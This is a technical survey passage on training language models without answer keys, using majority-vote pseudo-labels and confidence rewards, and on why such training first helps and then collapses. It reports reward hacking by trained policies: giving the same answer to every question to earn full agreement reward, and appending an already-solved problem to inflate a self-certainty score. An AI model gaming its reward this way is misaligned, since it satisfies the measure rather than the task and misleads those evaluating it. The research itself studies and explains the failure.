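Imperfect matching does more damage. Suppose the correct answer is 8/5, and two rollouts write 8/5, two write 1.6, three write 2 and one writes 3. A program that compares the literal text selects 2 as the most common answer, although half the rollouts are correct.

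### Two ways for a vote to be wrong

Even with perfect matching, a vote can select a wrong answer for two unrelated reasons. Wang and colleagues separate them by assuming that a question has two possible answers and that the policy gives the correct one with probability $\rho$. The policy's *favourite* is the answer it would give most often over endless samples. The favourite may be wrong, which happens when $\rho < \tfrac12$, or it may be correct but lose the vote by chance in a finite sample.

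Let $B$ be 1 if the favourite is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V$ be the probability that the majority of $m$ samples differs from the favourite. The probability $U$ of a wrong pseudo-label is then

$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V).$$

If the favourite is right, the label is wrong only when the sample misses it. If the favourite is wrong, missing it is the only way to get a correct label. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, limits the chance of a miss:

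$$V \le \exp\!\big(-2m\,(\rho - \tfrac12)^2\big).$$

The bound shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows, but $B$ doesn't depend on $m$ at all. The exact probabilities for two questions, each with a 60–40 split, show the consequence:

| Samples | Wrong label if the favourite is right ($\rho = 0.6$) | Wrong label if the favourite is wrong ($\rho = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 33 | 12% | 88% |
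| 65 | 5% | 95% |

Drawing more samples makes the model's most probable answer more likely to win the vote, whether or not that answer is correct. Over a whole dataset, the share of wrong labels therefore approaches the share of questions whose most probable answer is wrong, and no number of samples takes it lower. Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts on the AMC problems and found that larger groups made both labels and training more stable, as the bound suggests.

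When the samples contain more than two different answers, the correct one can win with far less than half the votes, because it only needs more votes than any other answer. A wrong answer can still win either by chance in the sampling or because it is the model's most likely answer.

When the most common answer is wrong, the samples alone generally can't show it. Imagine two questions on which the policy answers 12 in 60% of samples and 15 in the rest, with the same reasoning in each case. The correct answer is 12 for one question and 15 for the other. Every statistic computed from the responses has the same distribution for both questions, so none can tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires something else, such as an answer key, an outside check, or an assumption about how right and wrong answers behave. Prefix consistency relies on such an assumption, which Iwase and colleagues needed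 answer keys to test.

High agreement does not reveal whether the pseudo-labels are wrong either. In one run on AIME 2025, agreement within groups rose towards 100% while almost every pseudo-label stayed wrong. PC-Dr.DPO, the correction that Wang and colleagues propose, therefore addresses only the effects of unlucky samples.

### Voting on questions the model writes itself

TTRL and EMPO still require a supply of questions, but *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) generates its own. It makes two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them, and trains them alternately.

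The Challenger's reward depends on how evenly the Solver's answers split. The Solver answers each new question ten times, and $\hat p$ is the fraction of answers that match the most frequent one. The reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\,\big|\hat p - \tfrac12\big|,$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch, with a minimum of 0. A question on which all ten answers agree earns nothing, a 7–3 split earns 0.6, and an even split earns 1. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, of which R-Zero keeps those with three to seven votes for the leading answer. The Solver trains on these with a majority-vote reward, and the next round begins.

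Huang and colleagues justify the target of one half by arguing that the variance of a right-or-wrong reward is greatest there, which gives the policy the most to learn from. But $\hat p$ measures agreement rather than correctness, so a badly worded question with two readings can split the answers evenly and earn the full reward. A vote is also least reliable when the answers split evenly, so the Challenger learns to produce questions with the least reliable pseudo-labels.

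It worked all the same, for a while. These are averages over seven sets of mathematics problems after three rounds, along with a comparison in which the Challenger received no training:

| Base model | Before training | Untrained Challenger | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6% | 45.0% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6% | 52.1% | 53.7% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6% | 27.5% | 29.3% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

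Training Qwen3-4B on a human-labelled dataset gave an average of 50.6%, barely more than R-Zero. About two thirds of the gain for Qwen3-8B came without training the Challenger.

Meanwhile the labels got worse. Huang and colleagues checked them twice for the 4B model, taking first GPT-4o's and then Gemini's answers as correct:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pseudo-labels, according to GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | – |
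| Correct pseudo-labels, according to Gemini | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |
| Solver's mathematics average in the second check | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |

The two checks differ by up to 14 points, so the true level is uncertain, but both show a steep decline. The questions were getting harder. The round 1 Solver correctly answered 59% of the questions from round 1 but only 47% of those from round 3. A single model playing both roles did worse, with 32.6% of its labels correct by round 3.

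The Solver kept improving until round 3 and then declined. By round 3, Gemini rated more than half the labels as incorrect. A 0.6B model began to decline after round 1, when 70.6% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that label errors alone don't explain the decline.

### Practising recorded mistakes

*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes DiagEvo, which keeps R-Zero's reward for the question writer but also gives the question writer topics. After each round, a separate, frozen language model compares a response that disagreed with the pseudo-label with one that agreed, finds the earliest difference in their reasoning, and records it as an error cause. In one case, the Solver solved a logarithmic equation correctly but kept a root for which the logarithms were undefined, so the recorded cause was a missing domain check. The question writer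 then writes some questions freely and aims others at recorded causes. DiagEvo stops targeting a cause once the Solver's answers to the questions on it agree at least 70% of the time on average.

"Error" here means disagreement with the vote, so if the pseudo-label is wrong, the memory may record a sound step as a mistake. The 70% threshold also measures agreement.

DiagEvo also filters votes more strictly. Besides limiting the leading answer's share, it requires that answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. The group with four votes for 12 and three for 15 would fail, since 4/3 is about 1.33. This removes questions whose label could have changed if a few samples had come out differently, but a wrong answer with a clear lead still passes.

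Average accuracies on five sets of mathematics problems were:

| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | DiagEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0% | 60.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% | 67.8% | 72.3% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 35.9% | 46.0% | 52.7% |

On Qwen3-8B, removing the targeted questions lowered the average to 69.5%, and removing the required lead over the runner-up cost 1.4 points.

Wei and colleagues measured label quality against human-verified reference answers, a more careful check than Huang and colleagues had made. When topics were chosen freely and the only limits were on vote share, the proportion of correct pseudo-labels fell from 83% after the first round to 65% after the fifth. On the fifth-round questions, a Solver trained with the error memory voted correctly 72% of the time, and one trained with both the memory and the stricter filter did so 75% of the time. DiagEvo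 therefore slowed the decline but did not stop it. The 8B model's average mathematics score peaked in round 5 and fell in the next two rounds. Wei and colleagues used 600 questions with known answers to decide which round's model to keep.

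## Rewarding the model's confidence

A confidence reward needs only the probabilities that the policy assigned to tokens as it generated them, so unlike a vote, it can score any text, including proofs and stories.

Before generating each token, the policy assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its confidence is high if one token gets 0.99 and low if several get similar probabilities. This measures confidence in the wording, and only indirectly in whether the content is true. A policy that splits its probability evenly between "so" and "thus" is as uncertain at that token as one that splits it evenly between 12 and 15.

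### Five formulas

Let $p_t$ be the distribution from which the policy drew $y_t$, the token at position $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens. Its entropy, $H(p_t) = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$, is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The main confidence rewards are:

| Reward | Method | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Negative token entropy | EM-RL, RENT | $-\sum_t H(p_t)$ |
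| Log-probability of the response | EM-RL | $\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ |
| Probability of the response | RLSC | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ |
| Self-certainty | Intuitor | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel p_t)$ |
| Gap between the top two tokens | RLSF | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t \in a}\big(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\big)$ |

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced both versions of EM-RL. RENT averages the entropy over tokens instead of summing it. In the last row, $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities at position $t$, and the average covers only the $m$ tokens of the final answer $a$.

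Intuitor comes from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. Self-certainty measures how far each distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$, which treats all tokens in the vocabulary $\mathcal V$ alike:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel p_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\sum_{v}\log\frac{1/|\mathcal V|}{p_t(v)}.$$

Entropy, self-certainty and the top-two gap depend on the policy's distribution at each position, not on which token it samples. If responses were one token long, every rollout for a question would therefore get the same score under these rewards, and GRPO would have no reward differences to train on. A log-probability reward would still reinforce the likelier token. In longer responses, the first three rewards favour text that leaves the policy confident about what follows. Zhao and colleagues also tried maximising self-certainty directly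 as a differentiable loss, which sharpens every distribution regardless of what the policy writes. With this loss, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed.

### One pair of responses, two rankings

Suppose a policy with a vocabulary of four tokens writes two responses to the same question. Response A has five tokens. At each step, the policy gives the token it writes a probability of 0.85 and each of the other three 0.05. Response B has two tokens. At each step, the written token has a probability of 0.70, one alternative has 0.298, and the remaining two have 0.001 each. In this example, every token counts as part of the answer when computing the gap.

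| Reward | Response A | Response B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy, summed | −2.94 | −1.25 | B |
| Negative entropy, averaged | −0.59 | −0.62 | A |
| Log-probability, summed | −0.81 | −0.71 | B |
| Log-probability, averaged | −0.16 | −0.36 | A |
| Probability | 0.44 | 0.49 | B |
| Self-certainty | 0.90 | 2.46 | B |
| Top-two gap | 0.80 | 0.40 | A |

If a group contained only these two responses, GRPO would turn each row into advantages of +1 and −1, so the formula determines which response GRPO reinforces. Dividing by length is enough to reverse the order for both entropy and log-probability.

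Self-certainty is much higher for B, even though the policy's probabilities for its two leading tokens are closer together in B. The formula weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so nearly ruling out two unlikely tokens raises the score more than the closer split between the leading tokens lowers it. Real vocabularies contain 100,000 tokens or more, and almost all of the score comes from tokens that the policy would never write. Self-certainty can therefore rise a lot with hardly any change in what the policy is likely to write.

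### The assumption behind all five

Each of these rewards assumes that, among responses to the same question, the more confident ones are more often correct. Agarwal and colleagues state a looser version, that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident, and they report cases where this failed. Entropy minimisation did not improve Qwen2.5 at predicting individual people's value judgements, and the gains in mathematics were smaller on Llama 3.1 8B than on Qwen2.5. On most mathematics and coding tasks, EM-RL was competitive with training on known answers. However, the researchers used results on a validation set to stop each run early, and choosing the stopping point by accuracy requires some known answers.

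The assumption should be tested by comparing responses to the same question, because GRPO only compares responses within a question. Pooling responses across questions can be badly misleading. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time, always with high confidence, and a hard question correctly 10% of the time, always with low confidence. In a pool with equal numbers of responses to both questions, a random correct response has higher confidence than a random wrong one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Yet within either question, confidence does not help distinguish correct responses from wrong ones.

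Iwase and colleagues compared responses to the same problem, and on one model their token-probability measures ranked wrong answers above correct ones more often than not. Another check, used by He and colleagues, is how often the most confident response to each question is correct. Confidence helps identify correct answers only if this rate is higher than the average accuracy of all responses. Both tests need an answer key, so researchers can't run them on questions without one, where they would most like to use the reward.

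### Intuitor compared with answer checking

Zhao and colleagues trained models on 7,500 MATH problems, once with known answers and once with self-certainty as the only reward. They then tested them on mathematics, on LiveCodeBench, whose programming problems come with tests, and on CRUXEval-O, which asks for the output of a short program. Each cell gives accuracy before training, with GRPO on known answers, and with Intuitor:

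| Model | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench v6 | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.0 / 56.0 / 53.0 | 0.0 / 5.6 / 9.9 | 0.0 / 32.8 / 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.4 / 63.6 / 61.2 | 9.3 / 8.5 / 15.3 | 23.6 / 34.1 / 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 / 75.0 / 75.0 | 2.6 / 20.0 / 19.0 | 17.8 / 53.8 / 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.4 / 75.8 / 77.0 | 22.0 / 29.6 / 30.0 | 49.1 / 52.0 / 56.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 43.6 / 49.4 / 47.6 | 10.6 / 12.7 / 13.4 | 26.5 / 26.6 / 29.3 |
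| OLMo 2 7B SFT | 30.2 / 37.4 / 37.2 | 2.3 / 2.8 / 2.8 | 23.8 / 21.8 / 21.5 |

On mathematics, Intuitor scored within three points of GRPO in every comparison, and slightly higher than GRPO at 14B. It also learned faster at first. After ten updates, the 3B model trained with Intuitor scored 61.8% on MATH500, compared with 59.6% with GRPO.

Zhao and colleagues put more weight on the transfer to code, which I find less convincing. The large LiveCodeBench advantage appears in the two smallest Qwen models and disappears at 7B. At 3B it also depends on the penalty for drifting from the original model. The 3B model scored 15.3% with the default penalty of 0.005, but only 9.0% with a penalty of 0.0001 and 8.1% with none, no better than before training. Some of the change is probably in output format. In one published example, the untrained 3B model copies the placeholder "YOUR CODE HERE" from the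 prompt, but after 40 updates with Intuitor it writes a working program. The 1.5B model likewise started with near-zero scores because it answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense.

The method was also sensitive to its training setup. The original settings failed immediately on the larger models, which solved the given problem and then started on an unrelated one. Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more responses per question. On the Llama 3.2 3B base model, whose accuracy started near zero, training didn't help.

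### Confidence rewards for programming

Code would be a natural use for these rewards, since writing thorough tests takes a lot of work and equivalent programs are hard to group for voting. Jin, Zhao and colleagues tested four of the rewards in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (June 2026): self-certainty, average token entropy, average log-probability and the top-two gap. They averaged each over the whole response instead of just the answer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 6,753 competitive programming problems. For comparison, they ran GRPO with the problems' test cases.

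The confidence rewards raised accuracy at first. On LiveCodeBench v5, accuracy with the entropy reward peaked at 16.6% after 30 updates, above the 15.4% that GRPO reached at update 100. Accuracy then plateaued or declined with all four rewards, and with self-certainty it had fallen to 9.3% by update 200. Between updates 10 and 100, the average response with the confidence rewards shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while GRPO's stayed around 5,300. Words typical of reasoning became rarer and repetition increased.

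The model also got worse at mathematics. With the top-two gap, the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between updates 80 and 105.

Jin and colleagues then sampled eight responses per LiveCodeBench problem and compared the confidence scores of correct and wrong ones. After training on self-certainty, both groups scored higher than after GRPO, and their scores overlapped more on all four measures. The other three rewards had the same effect. Confidence had therefore become less useful for telling correct responses from wrong ones.

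Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite on MATH500, where self-certainty separated correct from wrong responses best after Intuitor training. Timing may explain some of the difference, since Zhao and colleagues' standard 3B run lasted 58 updates, while Jin and colleagues examined models after 105, when responses had already collapsed. Both studies also appear to pool responses from different questions, so neither establishes how well confidence ranks the responses to a single question.

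Model choice mattered a great deal too. These are single-attempt accuracies on LiveCodeBench v5:

| Model | GRPO with tests | Best confidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 16k-token limit in training | 18.5% | 14.5% (top-two gap) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.1% | 17.1% (top-two gap) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% | 41.5% (self-certainty) |

On Qwen3-4B, rewarding self-certainty beat rewarding success on real test cases by almost seven points and kept its lead to the end of the run. Jin and colleagues attribute this to "sufficient model capacity", but the larger 7B model did badly, so size can't be the whole explanation. The lead also disappeared on LiveCodeBench v6 (26.3% against 26.5%). On the other two models, random rewards did roughly as well as the confidence rewards.

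They advise using verifiable rewards where possible, and otherwise using confidence only early in training, with a moderate number of rollouts and a high sampling temperature, which makes the samples more varied. The high temperature helps only if training stops early enough. With self-certainty, a temperature of 1.2 gave a higher peak score than 0.8 (15.8% against 15.1%) but a lower final score (11.0% against 12.8%). Training directly on the 279 LiveCodeBench v5 problems delayed the shortening of responses until about update 70 but didn't prevent it.

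Using confidence as a warm-up before ordinary RLVR has produced mixed results. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B reached 67.2% on MATH500 after one pass through the data with Intuitor and one with GRPO, compared with 64.4% after two passes with GRPO. In code, 50 updates on self-certainty followed by 40 of GRPO reached 15.1%, about the same as GRPO from scratch. After 105 updates on self-certainty, GRPO recovered only to 12.0%. When GRPO started late after training on the entropy reward, it recovered to 14.8%, so the damage isn't always permanent.

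### How the formulas fail

He et al. compared majority voting with four confidence rewards on the same model (Qwen3-1.7B-Base) and 17,000 mathematics problems, tuning the settings separately for each method. All five methods make the model favour more strongly the responses it already prefers, but they failed in different ways.

**Using a response's probability as the reward made the policy confident and its answers too short.** Every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 100-token response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000 and a 200-token response about 1 in 1.4 billion. GRPO makes this worse. When one rollout in a group of eight is thousands of times more probable than the rest, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the others get about −0.38 each, however they compare with one another.

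**Rewarding low average entropy or high average log-probability led to repetition.** Once a policy starts repeating a line, the next token is easy to predict. Suppose a 100-token response has an average entropy of 0.5, and the policy then repeats its last line for another 900 tokens, each with an entropy of 0.01. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.059, so the reward rises sharply even though the policy has added nothing new. Under EM-RL's original sum, the same repetition would lower the reward slightly, because total entropy grows from 50 to 59.

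**Self-certainty declined slowly.** Along with majority voting, it kept the highest accuracy and didn't collapse within one pass through the data. Changing the number of rollouts or the size of the update batches hardly affected it, but it also improved the policy less than the other rewards did. He and colleagues suggest that moving the policy away from a uniform distribution is gentler than maximising probability directly. This fits the formula, which puts most of its weight on tokens that the policy would never write.

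That slow decline doesn't occur in every setting. In the code experiments with the 1.5B model, self-certainty had the worst final score of the four rewards. Zhao and colleagues also found that the policy learned to exploit the score when a frozen copy of the original model computed it. After about 100 updates, the policy began to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This easy extra text raised the average score while accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current policy avoided this in their run.

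### Correcting for length

Zhao and colleagues tested both the sum and the average of token log-probabilities as rewards. With the sum, Qwen2.5 3B quickly began writing shorter responses and lost accuracy. With the average, Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote increasingly long responses until training became unstable. The two tests aren't a clean comparison because they used different models, but the changes in length match what the formulas predict. Rewarding negative entropy led the 1.5B model to print the same character whatever the prompt. With the 3B model, performance peaked at about the same level as with self-certainty, then declined steadily as responses grew longer.

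He and colleagues suggest that replacing RLSC's product with a geometric mean or an average log-probability would probably stop responses from becoming too short. These two measures rank responses in the same order, because the geometric mean is the exponential of the average log-probability. Average log-probability was already one of the rewards in their comparison, and it failed because responses became repetitive. Either change would therefore probably replace overly short responses with repetitive ones.

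Averaging doesn't reliably prevent short responses either. All four rewards in the code study were averages, and the responses still shrank, probably because exploratory reasoning contains many uncertain tokens and leaving it out raises the average. In the study's tests of different settings, the entropy reward made responses either too short or too long. They fell below 1,400 tokens with 8 or 12 rollouts per question and grew to about 8,100, close to the limit, with 16. Where responses had grown too long, a penalty for drifting from the original model made them too short instead, without improving final accuracy.

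RLSF avoids the effect of trace length by scoring only the answer tokens, but neither comparison tested that version. One weakness is that a trace has usually stated its result before the final answer begins. The policy then only has to copy that result, so the gap will be close to 1 whether or not the result is correct.

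## Why training on a model's own signals helps and then collapses

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, by Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), was an early report of both the gains and the later collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward and called the method self-rewarded training (SRT). The reward is the same as in TTRL, but in their main experiments they trained on one set of questions and tested on others. The three training sets were 12,000 MATH problems, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 competition problems.

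For each training set, SRT's peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's. On MATH and the older AIME problems, it matched training with known answers. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates at about 75% of the final accuracy from training with known answers, then fell sharply. Training on MATH for more than two passes also led to a sharp fall.

The fall in accuracy coincided with a sudden rise in the majority-vote reward. By then the policy was writing nearly random tokens, followed by the same final answer for almost every question. Repeated practice on the same questions can't explain the collapse, because the peak on DAPO came during the first pass through the data. Each update used 16 questions, so training had used fewer than 10,000 questions by that peak.

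### One answer for every question

A policy that always gives the same answer earns the full majority-vote reward, because all its rollouts agree. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracks a run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base that ended this way. Average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Almost every final answer was 1, which is the correct answer to about 2.4% of the questions.

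A model's reasoning can stay correct after its final answers become wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a Qwen2.5-3B model after 846 updates on science questions, and both responses earned full reward. Asked to prepare a sucrose solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0.

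An explanation of collapse therefore has to account for why a model starts giving the same answer to unrelated questions after a period of rising accuracy, as well as why it grows more confident in wrong answers.

### The sharpening theorem

*Sharpening* means concentrating a model's probability on responses it already favours. He et al. prove that, under certain assumptions, training with a majority-vote reward sharpens the model on each question until it always gives the answer it gave most often at the start.

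Take one question, and let $r(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ ends in the majority answer and 0 otherwise. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from a reference policy, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

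where $Z$ is a normalising constant. Every response with the majority answer gains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to the rest. If the majority answer had a total probability of $p$ before the update and $p^*$ after it, then

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An update that reaches this optimum multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and the policy gives the majority answer 40% of the time, so the odds are 0.67. One such update raises the odds to 1.81, a probability of 64%. If each new policy becomes the reference for the next update, two more updates raise the probability to 83% and then 93%.

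Repeated updates drive the probability to 1. When it is close to 1, each ideal update multiplies the combined probability of the other answers by about $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 for $\beta = 1$.

Zhang and colleagues had already stated a similar result when they introduced CoVo. *Co-RL* (2026) derives one for GRPO without a penalty, for a question with two possible answers. If $p$ is now the probability of the correct answer and each group has $K$ rollouts, of which $C$ are correct, then $p$ changes at the rate

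$$\dot p = \eta\,p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\operatorname{sign}\!\left(C-\tfrac K2\right)\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The rate is positive above one half and negative below it, so voting pushes accuracy on the question away from 50% in whichever direction it already leans.

### What the theorem assumes

He et al. assume in their main text that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises with every update. But a probability can keep rising without approaching 100%. For example, it could go from 40% to 50%, 55% and 57.5%, halving its distance to 60% with each update and never reaching 60%.

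The proof in the paper's appendix uses the stronger condition that each update must cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal one. That is enough for convergence, but it can be much slower than with ideal updates. If every update covers a tenth of the distance and $\beta = 1$, the remaining gap shrinks by about 6% per update near the end, compared with 63% for ideal updates.

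GRPO may not meet even this condition. When a policy gives the majority answer 99% of the time, a group of eight rollouts is unanimous 92% of the time, and a unanimous group gives GRPO no learning signal. Under the formula in *Co-RL*, the gap eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of updates, so the policy still approaches certainty, but more slowly than geometrically.

He and colleagues checked their assumptions on four MATH problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 rollouts, which keeps groups mixed for much longer. Over 50 updates, the majority answer's share rose from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8%, and the majority answer stayed the same throughout.

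The theorem also assumes that the current policy becomes the new reference at every step. In practice, the drift penalty usually measures distance from a fixed copy of the original model. If the reference is fixed and the majority answer doesn't change, the odds of that answer can rise by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$ over the whole of training. The policy in the example would stop at 64%, however long training lasted.

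The penalties used in practice are far too weak for this limit to matter. He and colleagues used no penalty in their default runs. When they tried a weight of 0.005, for which the factor is $e^{200}$, it delayed collapse by only about 40 updates. Holding the majority answer at 90% in the example would take a weight of about 0.38. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of training better than its speed.

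A bigger problem is that sharpening doesn't explain a fall in accuracy to 2.4%. If every question settles on its initial majority answer, as in the theorem, accuracy should usually rise to that of the original model's vote and stay there.

The theorem also does not explain how TTRL took Qwen2.5-Math-7B past that level, a result He and colleagues confirmed against a vote over 1,024 samples. The theorem treats each question separately, but in both cases training on some questions must have changed the majority answers to others.

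### Rise and fall on 17,000 questions

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with rewards based on majority votes and, separately, with rewards based on known answers. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, the majority-vote run at first matched or beat the run with known answers. Later, its reward kept rising while its test accuracy fell and fewer of its rewards agreed with the answer key.

Some settings strongly affected how soon training collapsed. With eight or fewer rollouts per question, training stayed stable for one pass through the data. It collapsed within 220 updates with 16 rollouts and within 180 updates with 32. Splitting each batch of 64 questions into 64 separate updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because most updates used responses from an outdated policy.

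More rollouts hasten collapse, even though they make the vote more reliable. A possible explanation from He and colleagues is that a larger group strengthens the push towards the majority answer, which helps at first but later speeds up the failure. Wang and colleagues, however, had found larger groups more stable on the much smaller AMC set.

When they combined the most stable settings, the policy still collapsed at around 1,000 updates, after roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that the pattern may be a fundamental limitation of these rewards rather than a tuning problem. Their tests support this for the settings they tried, but they did the tuning on only one model.

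They also trained the model on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. After 100 passes, the model's most likely response had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

Training on one problem could correct the model's answer to another. He et al. chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was usually wrong and trained on each separately. The model's answers to two problems outside the training data changed from wrong to right. These were the same two problems whose answers had become right when the model trained on them directly, so their answers were probably easy to change. The result doesn't show how common such transfer is.

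### Small question sets that don't collapse

The number of questions turned out to matter more than most settings. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO for exactly 600 updates, with 32 questions in each update. Because the number of updates was fixed, the policy saw questions from the small sets far more often:

| Questions in the training set | Average visits to each question | Result after 600 updates |
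|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | about 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | about 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | about 2 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | about 1 | Collapse |

The researchers repeated the three smallest settings with three random seeds. Training on 32 questions never caused collapse, and training on 512 always did.

They then picked 32 questions for which the most common answer among 64 samples was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Training used eight rollouts. In a few early updates, only one or two of the 32 pseudo-labels were correct, and after 100 updates none were. The policy became steadily more certain of the wrong answers, yet its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

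He and colleagues attribute this to local overfitting, in which the policy memorises answers to a few questions without changing much elsewhere. After 600 updates on 32 questions, the policy's divergence from the original model was only 0.057, about half the figure for 512 questions. The small change explains why the wrong labels did little damage, but not why test scores went up.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

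Wilson and colleagues attribute such gains to the update shared by all questions in a batch. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, they found that a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that question. A wrong pseudo-label therefore has little effect on its own question and matters mainly through its contribution to the shared update.

They split the majority-vote update into a part that points the same way as the update from known answers and a part at right angles to it:

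$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-s)\,G_{\text{known}} + E_\perp.$$

The number $s$ is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the useful update that voting fails to deliver. *Misdirection*, $m$, is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{known}}$. Shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, while misdirection changes what the policy learns. The cosine between the two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, is

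$$\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2+m^2}}.$$

Suppose 100 wrong labels each add an error of length 1 to the model's update. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their sum has a length of about 10. If they all point the same way, the length is 100. With 400 wrong labels, the lengths are about 20 and 400. The useful part of the update grows in proportion to the number of questions, as shared errors do, because lessons such as careful algebra apply to many questions. Large batches therefore dilute unrelated errors but not shared ones, so the relationship between errors matters more than the number of wrong labels.

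This appears to conflict with an error bound from Wang and colleagues, in which systematic label errors leave a term that more data may not remove. But the bound only limits how bad the result can be. It depends on how far the labels are from the truth, not on whether errors on different questions push the weights in the same direction.

### Measuring the two updates

To test the idea, Wilson and colleagues computed both updates from the same responses on five models. Even two updates based on known answers don't point in exactly the same direction if they come from different questions. The researchers therefore split the questions in half and used the agreement between two known-answer updates as the benchmark. They also estimated what the cosine between the vote and known-answer updates would be with unlimited questions:

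| Model | Known answers vs known answers | Majority vote vs known answers | Estimate for unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

On all five models, the majority-vote update points in the same direction as the known-answer update, within the margin of error. Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.

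In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer but some correct rollouts. To a first approximation, the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these questions, almost entirely because of the other questions in the batch.

The main comparison leaves out questions on which every rollout was right or every rollout was wrong, because rewards based on known answers produce no update there. Rewards based on voting still do, and when every rollout is wrong, they can only reinforce a wrong answer. With the omitted questions included, the estimated cosine for Qwen3-4B-Base was still about 1 (0.985), but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The extra errors mostly averaged out but made each update noisier.

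### Random and systematic label errors

Wilson and colleagues then corrupted the known-answer rewards on purpose. Flipping each reward with probability $\varepsilon$ turns a reward of $r$ into an expected reward of

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r.$$

GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the constant $\varepsilon$ and leaves the original update multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. This holds exactly when GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update points in the same direction but is only 40% as long.

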